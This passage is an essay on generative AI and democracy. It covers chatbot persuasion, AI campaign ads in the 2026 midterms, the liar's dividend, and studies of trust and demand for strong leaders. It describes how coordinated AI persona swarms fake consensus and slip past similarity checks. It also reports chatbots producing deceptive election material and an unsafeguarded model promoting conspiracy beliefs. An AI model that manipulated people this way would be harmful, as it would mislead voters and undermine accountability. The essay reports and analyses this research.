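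Suppose one voter in fifty has such a conversation, each of them moves 10 points, and 40 per cent of that movement lasts until election day. The average opinion across the electorate would then move by 0.08 points. A rival campaign's chatbot would cancel part of that, and a change of a few points in someone's opinion of a candidate often doesn't change their vote.

In 2025 the political scientists Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of getting people to pay attention, against about $100 for traditional campaigning. They also judged that campaigns could expand traditional methods, such as television advertising, much more easily than they could find large numbers of people willing to talk to a chatbot.

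*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public, and KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes personalised outreach to voters. The people who reply may well be those who already follow politics closely, and they are often the hardest to persuade.

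When voters start the conversation themselves, they ask chatbots factual political questions much more often than they ask for judgements, such as whom to vote for, according to research summarised in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Bode and Groome also cite a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In another study they describe, chatbots and AI search summaries gave correct answers to questions about when, where and how to vote roughly 92 to 95 per cent of the time, though less often in Spanish. The errors matter even if nobody was trying to persuade anyone, because a wrong answer about a polling place can keep someone from voting.

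Small effects can still decide elections as close as Peru's in 2026. AI persuasion damages democracy if voters decide based on falsehoods they cannot check, or if one side can keep its rivals from using the same tools. Winning a close race with a better chatbot does not by itself damage democracy, because campaigns are supposed to persuade people.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 American midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026). About 90 per cent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

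The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising, found 33 AI ads in May, with about $20 million behind them, and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October it had found 220 (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). More than 70 per cent of the videos did not disclose that they used AI (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

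These figures are minimums, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI. The researchers relied on disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, so they were more likely to catch a fake speech than AI-generated scenery. The figures also overstate AI's role in one way, because they count all the money spent on running an ad that used AI, even if the AI only improved some of the footage. Total advertising spending in the campaign passed $7 billion in late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so known AI ads accounted for less than 3 per cent of the money. The increase since 2024 looks large mainly because the estimate for that year was only $50,000.

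James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was among the most frequent targets. In June a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads that used AI to mock him. One showed a lifelike Talarico in a dress, singing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things", and another showed him as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". The ads had appeared on Facebook screens roughly 1.4 million times by 22 June, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026).

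The ads mixed invention with things Talarico had actually said, which makes them harder to dismiss, even though few viewers can have taken the song for a real performance. He had compared the southern border to a front porch with a welcome mat "and a lock on the door". One ad showed him rolling out the mat for cheering men with guns and left out the lock. The song implied he wanted to change the sex of everyone's children, although he had said he opposed gender surgery for minors. An earlier ad from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee showed an AI version of him reading aloud posts he had written. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, so the ban did not cover ads released in March and June.

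After Talarico won, NPR published a report by Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Following heavy Republican losses across the country, Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads. The strategists understand campaigns, but they also have reasons to blame the result on inexperience with a new tool. The losses don't show whether the ads swayed voters either, because a candidate who lost by four points might have lost by six without them.

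There were plenty of other reasons for Republicans to lose. The president's party usually does badly in midterms. In Texas, Talarico won even though only 27 per cent of the roughly $96 million spent on ads in the Senate race over two weeks in late September and early October favoured him, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). His victory is therefore almost as much evidence against the effectiveness of ordinary ads as against that of AI ads.

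Talarico also used the fakes against the people who made them. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an ad in which he walks past rows of televisions playing the attacks and denies them one by one. Another of his ads carries the line "Made by humans, not AI". The fakes may have lowered some voters' opinion of him while his replies raised others', and the result shows only the combined effect. Sarah Kreps, who had earlier tested AI-written letters on state legislators, told Axios that the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, would probably have done better to present Talarico's real quotes on their own (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026).

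A convincing measurement would need chance to decide which voters saw the ads. Governor Rick Perry of Texas allowed this in 2006, when he let political scientists randomise where and when his television ads started. His support rose sharply where they ran, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on the AI ads of 2026. The midterms count against the most dramatic forecasts, because one side made nearly all the AI ads and still lost badly. But we can't tell from the result whether the ads won over half a per cent of voters, had no effect, or drove some voters away.

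In a Utah Valley University experiment, deepfakes changed opinions about as much as real recordings did, and participants found them at least as credible, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. This suggests that a fake ad would be about as powerful as a real one, and real ones usually do little. When Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018, their best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising changed Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. But AI can show an opponent doing something that never happened, with only a few hours' work. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that such an image can leave an emotional impression even on people who know it is fake.

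The ads can also do harm without changing votes. Talarico spent paid airtime telling Texans that he was not a member of the Chinese Communist Party, time he could have used to explain what he wanted to do in office. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that these videos mostly please online influencers who already support the candidate, which brings in donations and followers. If so, failing to sway voters won't stop campaigns from making more.

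The 2024 findings come from a year when campaigns barely used AI. According to Tuquero, people who wanted to mislead voters that year still relied mostly on staged or misdescribed images. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found almost no evidence of AI affecting that year's European elections. The institute found only 16 viral AI fakes or falsehoods in the British campaign, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. So little material could hardly have had much effect, which makes 2024 a poor guide to elections with far more AI content.

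In Indonesia's 2024 election, the party Golkar used AI to make Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, appear to endorse its candidates. Soon afterwards Suharto's former son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency (NPR, 2024). But he had led most polls for months, so his victory is weak evidence that AI ads work, just as Talarico's is weak evidence that they don't.

### One operator with thousands of accounts

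Most people who see an ad know that its sponsor wants something from them, but people who see synthetic consensus think they are hearing from other citizens. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to the responses they get, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

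A swarm might begin by mapping which communities exist on a platform and what their members believe. Its personas then join, talk about local matters in the local slang, and build up a history. When the operator wants to spread a claim, each persona words it to suit its own community, and others like or repeat it. This activity leads the platform's ranking software to show the posts to more people. Real users notice that gardeners, veterans and students all seem to agree, and some start repeating the claim themselves, so part of the invented consensus becomes real. Varied wording and timing also help a swarm escape the similarity checks that caught older bots.

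By the formula for correlated opinions, 5,000 accounts that all serve one operator's purpose carry only as much information as one person. A swarm looks decentralised because its posts come from many accounts, but one person or organisation chooses its goal and can stop it. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election, needed hundreds of paid staff, and some of them later talked to reporters. A swarm has no staff to recruit or pay, or who might talk to reporters. The argument about concentrated power therefore applies here on a small scale, although running a swarm doesn't give its operator control over collective decisions. But some operators already hold office or are seeking it, and according to the paper, domestic politicians and parties are now major sources of disinformation.

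When the paper came out in January 2026, the evidence was mostly piecemeal. Experiments had shown that AI could persuade people, and campaigns in several countries had used deepfakes. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda had copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visited, apparently so that language models would be trained on them. According to the paper, whether the larger harms occur depends on how platforms and governments respond.

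In the paper's best-measured case, the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper attributes this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. AI could plausibly produce many more posts, but it is less clear that it would widen their audience. If the posts mainly reached people who already agreed with them, additional posts would mostly reach the same people. AI swarms would have to get into communities that don't yet agree, and nobody has measured how well they do that during an election.

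In an unauthorised experiment between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as, among others, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They dropped plans to publish after the forum's moderators objected. The experiment came fairly close to a real-world test of fake consensus, because it used a real forum whose users did not know they were talking to software. But those users had come to have their views challenged, and the accounts did not pretend to agree with one another, so it tested the influence of fake individuals more than that of fake consensus.

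Since then, the number of AI-written posts has grown, including in political forums, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. This does not necessarily mean there are more swarms, because much of the text could come from individuals who like how a chatbot phrases things. No published study seems to have identified a full swarm during an election and measured its effect on opinion. This is weak reassurance, because a well-run swarm would go unnoticed.

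### Political falsehoods for money

Some people who make false political content don't care who wins. In 2016, young people in Veles, a town in North Macedonia, ran more than a hundred websites about American politics, many of them full of invented stories favouring Donald Trump. They did it for advertising revenue, and pro-Trump stories attracted the most clicks.

AI has made that business much cheaper. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that Reset Tech, a non-profit that investigates online manipulation, had found more than 150 anonymous YouTube channels using cheap AI tools to make videos attacking Britain's Labour government. The videos often told false stories about Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time, and in some of them he or his ministers faced arrest. The channels had published more than 56,000 videos, had 5.3 million subscribers, and drew almost 1.2 billion views in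 2025. Reset Tech thought the people behind them were opportunists who wanted to make money from divisive subjects, and did not link them to a party or a foreign state. YouTube took the channels down.

Those figures come to about 21,000 views per video. At an illustrative rate of $1 per thousand views, an average video would bring in about $21. That wouldn't cover a day of someone's time writing, recording and editing, but it would yield a profit if software wrote the script and read it aloud in a few minutes. The channel owner could then publish twenty more videos and see which ones get the most views. Owners can also copy what is getting views on other channels, so 150 strangers can end up telling the same story about the same politician without coordinating.

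This case fits the weak form of the claim best of the cases here. A party that fakes its opponent's speech wants office, and a swarm's operator may want more than that, but these producers want advertising money and would attack a different government next year if that paid better. They need only wide access to AI, since closed models and ordinary voice software can make their content.

Nobody has shown that the videos changed what viewers believed or how they voted. The videos had a billion views, but one enthusiast can account for hundreds of them. Labour was already unpopular, and channels that chase clicks tend to tell people what they want to hear, so the videos may have hardened opinions more than they changed them. To show democratic harm, researchers would have to find that viewers judged the government on things it had not done, and that enough of them did so to weaken voters' ability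 to hold it to account.

YouTube decides which videos to recommend and which to pay for, so a critic could say that this business depends on concentrated power. But neither YouTube nor the companies that made the AI tools had to want these videos to exist. YouTube's control over payments also makes this problem easier to address than most, because a platform that stops paying for invented news removes the reason to make it. However, the platform earns money from the same ads, which gives it some reason to act slowly.

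## Does widespread AI content make people distrust what is true?

The YouTube channels that invented arrests of Keir Starmer can harm democracy whether or not viewers believe them. People who have seen dozens of invented arrests may assume a genuine report of one is also made up, and so ignore something that ought to affect their vote.

This kind of disbelief had political consequences before generative AI was in wide use. Ali Bongo, then president of Gabon, stopped appearing in public after a stroke in October 2018. When he gave a televised New Year address, some opponents called the video a deepfake, and a week later a group of soldiers attempted a coup, which failed. Analysts who examined the video found no proof of forgery. According to *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), the allegation helped spur the coup attempt.

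Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told Axios that bad actors can dismiss real evidence as a deepfake, and that people who see a lot of artificial media may stop caring what is true. He worries more about these effects than about AI-made media duping people. Ferrara argues that credulity and cynicism both undermine accountability. An official can escape blame if the public believes a false alibi or no longer believes any accusation.

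Less trust is not always harmful, though. Suppose four people see the same 100 news reports, 80 true and 20 false.

| Reader | True reports believed | False reports believed | Gap between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 80 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 25 points |
| Wary | 40 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 25 points |
| Choosy | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 85 points |
| Confused | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 0 points |

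The wary reader believes a third as many falsehoods as the trusting reader, but also rejects half the true reports, including any that would justify voting the government out. The choosy reader also trusts the news less than the trusting reader does, but is much better informed. The confused reader does no better than chance at telling true reports from false ones.

A survey that measures only how much people trust the news would show little difference between the wary reader and the confused one, and would show the choosy reader's better judgement as a decline in trust. To find out whether AI makes trust less accurate, researchers have to show people items already known to be true or false, and see whether the gap shrinks between how often people believe the true items and how often they believe the false ones. Few studies have done this so far.

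### Politicians who call real scandals fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a response, written by the researchers, that falsely claimed the story was misinformation. One version of the response stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

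When participants had read about the scandal, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations across the experiments, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of participants opposed supporting a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when the politician called the story fake. Even people from the other party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

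It is less clear that this benefit depends on people knowing about fakes. In the remaining experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the plain denial by only 0.06, which could easily be chance. Politicians have always been able to deny things, so the dividend may be no larger today than in the past. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may themselves work better now that people expect fakes, but their experiment could not test this.

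The experiments also do not show why the claims worked. In the last experiment, the share of participants who believed that the politician had said the words fell from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent. Earlier experiments used less precise questions about belief and mostly found no such fall. Some participants may have believed the story and still admired a politician who was willing to challenge the press. Compared with silence, the claims did not reduce trust in the media, but only 23 to 33 per cent of participants trusted the media to begin with.

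Participants who watched the scandal on video were much harder to win over. Schiff and colleagues ran four tests in which the politician called a genuine video a deepfake, and the claim raised support in only one. In that test, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised it by 0.14 standard deviations.

### Whether video still settles the matter

The results for video are the most reassuring in this research, but probably also the most out of date. When the last experiment ended, an ordinary person could not make a convincing video of a politician by typing a sentence. If people believed video because it was hard to fake, the earlier calculation about evidence suggests that they should believe it less now that faking it is easy.

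The experiments offer slight evidence of this change. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent, and the only successful denial of a video came in the later experiment. But that experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and it recruited participants through a different survey company. The wording could also have mattered, since politicians in the text version only had to deny a story, whereas those in the video version had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake.

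Politicians have noticed that they can use AI as an excuse. In September 2025 a video circulated that showed someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. President Trump's staff had indicated that it was real, but Trump said it was probably AI, and added that if something really bad happened he might have to blame AI. This trivial incident does not show that voters accept the excuse. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the video tests with people who have seen what current tools can make.

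Real scandals also come with evidence that the experiments left out. Schiff and colleagues cropped news banners from the videos so that opinions of the outlet would not affect the results. Outside an experiment, voters may know who filmed a video, and reporters can look for the original recording or other witnesses. A denial is most likely to succeed when an anonymous clip is the only evidence.

The liar's dividend fits the weak form of the claim well, because the fakes that make a denial plausible can come from people with no common purpose. The politician who makes the denial doesn't need to use AI or control anything, and may only want to be re-elected.

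### Doubt without deception

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick reported early evidence that a fake can leave people unsure instead of fooling them. In an experiment published in 2020, they showed about 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The full video ends by revealing the trick, but some participants saw shorter versions without the ending. About one in six participants believed Obama had said the words. Removing the ending did not noticeably raise that share, but it raised the share who were unsure from about 28 per cent to more than 35 per cent. Unsure participants also trusted news on social media less, although people who already distrusted it may have been quicker to doubt the video.

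Warnings can have the same effect. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in 2022 that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos but no better at spotting fake ones. The warnings made people more like the confused reader in the earlier example, not the choosy one.

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. Some photographs had a credit, and some AI images had a label. On average, the type of picture made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter.

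But participants often could not recall where the picture had come from, and many who had seen the real photograph thought it was synthetic. People who thought the picture was synthetic were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was authentic. An honest outlet can therefore lose readers who wrongly suspect it of using AI. The 10-point figure may overstate the damage, because Adena and colleagues could randomize which picture people saw but not what they believed about it. Readers who already disliked the outlet may have been more inclined to suspect it of using AI.

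Such suspicion has some basis. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of American news articles. On that estimate, readers who assume that AI helped write every article would be wrong about most of them. AI use also does not necessarily make an article inaccurate, since a reporter can use AI to write up facts they have checked.

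Sarah Kreps told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring, and that people may come to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise. That would be a reasonable habit for people who have no time to check, but it would also help anyone who doesn't want the public to act on a true report, because proving it usually takes longer than the story stays in the news.

### What readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung did

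The best evidence against a general collapse of trust comes from a study conducted with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the newspaper to find out what readers do after learning how hard AI fakes are to spot.

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people took a short quiz that the paper offered by email and in a pop-up window. About 94 per cent of them were subscribers. Half the quiz-takers, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had made. The others saw similar pictures and had to say which countries they came from. The AI quiz was much harder, with 28 per cent of questions answered correctly, compared with 88 per cent in the geography quiz.

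People who took the AI quiz became more worried about disinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in every source they rated also fell slightly. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the Süddeutsche fell by 0.02 from 2.91, and trust in the tabloid Bild fell by 0.05 from 0.82. If anything, readers distinguished slightly more between the two papers afterward, though an ordinary poll would not detect either change.

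Yet in the three days after the quiz, people who had seen the AI pictures visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 per cent more often than the comparison group. This result comes from about 6,000 participants whose quiz answers Campante and colleagues could match with records of what they read. The extra visits went mainly to political and economic news, and visits to sport pages did not increase. Within three weeks, the difference between the groups was no longer distinguishable from zero.

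The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 97 per cent of the AI group still subscribed, roughly one percentage point more than in the comparison group. Because few people cancel in five months, that one point means about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues estimate that the newspaper would gain about €456,000 a year as a result.

Their explanation is that people value a news source for how much better it is than the alternatives. If AI makes every source less certain but a careful newspaper can check some of what it prints, the newspaper loses less trust than social media does. Readers can then trust the newspaper slightly less than before but value it more. This matches the earlier example of the newspaper that traced where videos came from.

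This result has limits. Nearly all the participants already paid for the paper and trusted it almost as much as the scale allowed. Someone who trusts no newspaper has no similar source to turn to, and may respond to the same quiz by giving up on the news. In an extension of Campante and colleagues' model, trusted outlets can also charge more as misinformation spreads, so people who can't afford a subscription might be left with the sources that got worse. The experiment measured what people read, not whether they came to believe more true things.

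The change in attitudes may not last either. A follow-up survey of a different 1,683 people in February 2026 found no detectable effect on concern or trust. A larger trial will test whether teaching people to spot deepfakes works better than showing them how bad they are at it. Its registered plan, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, describes dividing about 150,000 subscribers of a large German outlet into three groups and offering one group an article and quiz on how to recognise deepfake videos.

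### AI that corrects false beliefs

AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs, including some that evidence seemed unlikely to change. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

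This result suggests that people still respond to evidence. Human fact-checkers rarely have time to answer each believer's own reasons, but a chatbot can do so for millions of people at once.

AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In a 2026 follow-up, Costello, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version of the model without its usual safeguards was as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it, and the ordinary version did almost as well. Participants rated the model more highly when it promoted the theory. But instructing the model to use only accurate information made it far less able to promote conspiracies, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. True claims therefore seem to have an advantage only when somebody requires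 the model to be accurate.

Ordinary chatbots have done well on false claims about elections when nobody has instructed them to mislead. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested six chatbots, which Bode and Groome list as Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers modeled their questions on the profiles and posts of real election deniers, and asked about rigged machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six chatbots declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, but they made smaller mistakes. For example, Claude correctly rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing a single worker, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

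Two other tests support this finding. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4 per cent of the time. But Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedged answers to 22 per cent of the claims, and Gemini to 18 per cent. Such answers can leave voters unsure about a well-established fact without deceiving them.

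The other test used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results varied more. NPR found that Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to.

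The Brennan Center also asked AI tools for deceptive election material, and every tool it tested produced some convincing examples, such as a fake federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers showed this material to the chatbots and asked whether it was authentic, most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves.

A chatbot can check a claim about voting machines against court rulings, audits and news reports, but a new picture of someone stuffing a ballot box may have no public record to check it against. One solution is for the company whose AI makes an image to put a digital label in the file. California now requires this, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots weren't checking for the labels. Getting them to do so should be easier than teaching them to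 recognise fakes from the picture alone.

Some other safeguards improved before the midterms, while others weakened. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the image tests on six generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. According to Ahmed, ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons, but Gemini had dropped its visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

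Brennan's authenticity test used fakes, so it measures how often chatbots take fakes for real pictures. The opposite mistake, rejecting real pictures, matters more for the liar's dividend, and chatbots make it too. In June 2025, when newspapers published photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles, Grok wrongly attributed the pictures to Afghanistan in 2021. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the reports of the troops' conditions could then cite Grok's answer as if it were an independent check.

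Whether AI correction offsets the doubt AI creates also depends on who uses it. About half of American adults now use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), but very few have asked them about the election. Costello's participants had agreed to talk to a model about their beliefs, but a person who suspects that everything is fake may never ask, or may not believe the answer. One way round this is to reach people before a rumour does, and *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tests AI-written articles and chatbot conversations that do so.

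### Trust that fell before generative AI

Public trust was already declining in many democracies when generative AI tools appeared. The most complete study, by Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues (2025), combined more than 3,000 surveys conducted in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. In democracies, trust in parliaments fell by about nine percentage points on average between 1990 and 2019, and trust in governments and parties fell too. Generative AI can't have caused these declines, because the data end three years before ChatGPT was released.

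Bartels found almost no change in Europeans' trust in parliaments from the early 2000s to 2019. This is compatible with what Valgarðsson and colleagues found, because their study covers a longer period and many countries outside Europe. They also found that trust in the civil service and the courts was broadly stable, and that trust in the police rose. People seem to have become unhappy with elected politicians in particular, which we would not expect if they had stopped believing evidence of any kind.

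Trust in the American media has fallen much further. In Gallup's surveys, 72 per cent of Americans trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount in 1976, and 32 per cent did in 2016. The figure recovered to 45 per cent in 2018 and then fell to 28 per cent by 2025. The last part of that fall overlaps with the spread of generative AI, but the drop to 32 per cent and the 13-point rise that followed both came before it.

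Distrust of what is true has many causes older than AI. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, blame social media for spreading falsehoods and rewarding divisive posts. The Brennan Center's Lawrence Norden, interviewed in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, said that most Americans used to take it for granted that their elections worked. Over two decades, he said, election security had improved vastly, but the subject had become extremely politicised and the president himself now repeated falsehoods about it. If he is right, many Americans have come to trust their elections less as the elections became more trustworthy, and AI was not needed to make their trust less accurate.

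The trend in trust alone is unlikely to show how much AI has contributed to the decline. A fall of nine points over 29 years is about 0.3 points a year. If AI had doubled that rate since late 2022, trust would now be about 1.2 points lower than without AI. A single poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Many polls together could detect such a change, but AI's effect would be hard to separate from those of inflation, wars and the aftermath of the pandemic, which affected trust in the same years.

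Comparisons between places or groups would be more informative. Good AI tools reached some languages earlier than others, and some platforms label or remove AI content while others don't. If AI lowers trust, people who see more AI content should lose trust sooner than similar people who see less. They should also lose the most trust in the kinds of evidence that AI fakes best. That pattern would help separate AI's effect from other causes of distrust, since anger about the economy might turn voters against a government but gives them no reason to doubt a photograph of a flood.

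Even then, researchers would need to know whether the doubts were justified. They could show a similar mix of real and fake items to a new sample every year, as survey researchers already do with questions about trust. People would be adapting well if they believed fewer of the fakes but just as many of the real items. If belief in both fell, they would be rejecting true information along with the false, and a politician caught on camera would have a better chance of escaping blame by calling the footage fake.

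## Would a loss of shared trust lead to concentrated power anyway?

People who can no longer tell which reports are true may want someone to take charge. If a loss of shared trust regularly brings a ruler to power, the strong form of the claim fails, because harm that began with many separate users of AI would still end in concentrated power. Power could also pass to the organisations that certify what is genuine, or to governments that monitor everyone's use of AI to stop the damage.

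### Do people who see disorder want a strong leader?

In *Our Country Needs a Strong Leader Right Now*, Sprong, Jetten and colleagues (2019) measured how much 6,112 students in 28 countries perceived *anomie*, a breakdown of their society's moral standards and leadership. Students who perceived more breakdown were more likely to agree that their country needed a strong leader. But the correlation was only 0.23, so perceived breakdown accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. Support for a strong leader was more strongly linked to national wealth, and was higher among students in poorer countries.

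The wording of the questions also matters. Sprong and colleagues define a strong leader as someone who will use any means necessary, including undemocratic ones, but the statements they showed to students mentioned only strong leaders and strong leadership. A student who wanted a competent prime minister could agree with those statements. The average answer was 5.25 out of 7. The paper also cites a more explicit Ipsos poll from 2018, in which 52 per cent of respondents across 25 countries agreed that fixing their country required a strong leader willing to break the rules, and 21 per cent disagreed.

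Experiments give better evidence about causes. *Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders, new psychology study shows* (Dolan, 2025) describes three experiments that Jasper Neerdaels and colleagues ran with 846 Americans. In the first, people who read about a future United States with eroding morals and ineffective leaders felt more powerless and supported authoritarianism more than people who read about a cooperative and well-run country. In the second, people who imagined having no influence over the government found politics more confusing. In the third, a text that made politics seem uncertain increased support for a strong leader who might bypass democratic principles.

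The third experiment is the most relevant to AI, because a flood of fakes could make politics hard to follow even if nothing else had gone wrong. But participants answered immediately after reading about an imagined situation, and people often endorse things in a survey that they would not vote for. Neerdaels and colleagues found the same chain of attitudes in a 2006 survey of 1,504 Germans, but the link was small. Neither they nor Sprong and colleagues followed the same people for years to see whether those who became more confused later voted for authoritarians.

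The strong leader people want may be progressive rather than authoritarian. In *Moral Polarization Predicts Support for Authoritarian and Progressive Strong Leaders*, Crimston, Selvanathan and Jetten studied 1,664 people in Britain, Australia and the United States. Those who thought their society was morally divided also saw more breakdown in it, and supported both kinds of leader more strongly.

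### People who want disorder

Some people would welcome the disorder. *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) describes a *need for chaos*, a desire to start again by destroying the established order. The paper measures this desire in eight surveys of Americans between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 participants in total. The basic scale has seven statements, including "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". In the first survey, the average score was 0.17 out of 1. Most people rejected most of the statements, but a minority agreed with many of them.

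Petersen and colleagues then showed participants real rumours about Democratic and Republican politicians. Among participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the need for chaos scale, willingness to share the rumours was about 10 percentage points higher and belief in them about 7 points higher. Party supporters preferred rumours about the other side, but people with high scores were willing to spread rumours about both. They were less likely to say they chose a rumour because it was true, and more likely to say it would amuse their friends or mobilise people against groups they disliked.

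High scores were most common among people who would take risks to gain status and who also felt lonely or looked down on. Fear of losing one's own place in society was more strongly linked to the need for chaos than worry about the status of one's group. But people with high scores don't form a movement. Black men had the highest average score, while white men scored lower on average but reacted more strongly when they felt their status was under threat. Petersen and colleagues regard these groups as political adversaries, which would make it hard for one leader to unite them.

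These surveys covered only Americans and recorded what people said they might share, not what they shared. They also can't show that the need for chaos causes the sharing. If it does, cheap AI would help people with a strong need for chaos more than most, because they could produce convincing rumours as well as pass them on.

People who deeply distrust institutions can still trust a powerful leader who attacks them. *A need for chaos powers some Americans’ support for Elon Musk* (Young and Arceneaux, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,600 Americans in early 2025, when Musk was advising the Department of Government Efficiency on deep cuts to the federal government. People with a high need for chaos trusted Musk, the department and President Trump more than others did, even after accounting for party and ideology. They also had less trust in journalists, the federal government and people in general.

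That partly supports the objection, but trusting someone to tear down an agency is different from wanting that person to rule unchecked. PsyPost reported that in an earlier study led by Arceneaux, roughly 20 per cent of people had a high need for chaos, and many of them wanted to rebuild institutions without violence. A candidate might win votes from both this group and people who want order, but would struggle to please both in office.

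The experiments make it plausible that confusion increases the number of people willing to accept a strongman, but whether one takes over depends more on parties, courts and soldiers. Public demand for a strongman is not enough to concentrate power, as Keiko Fujimori has so far found in Peru, and by Bartels's account leaders in Hungary and Poland concentrated power without needing it.

### Who decides what is genuine?

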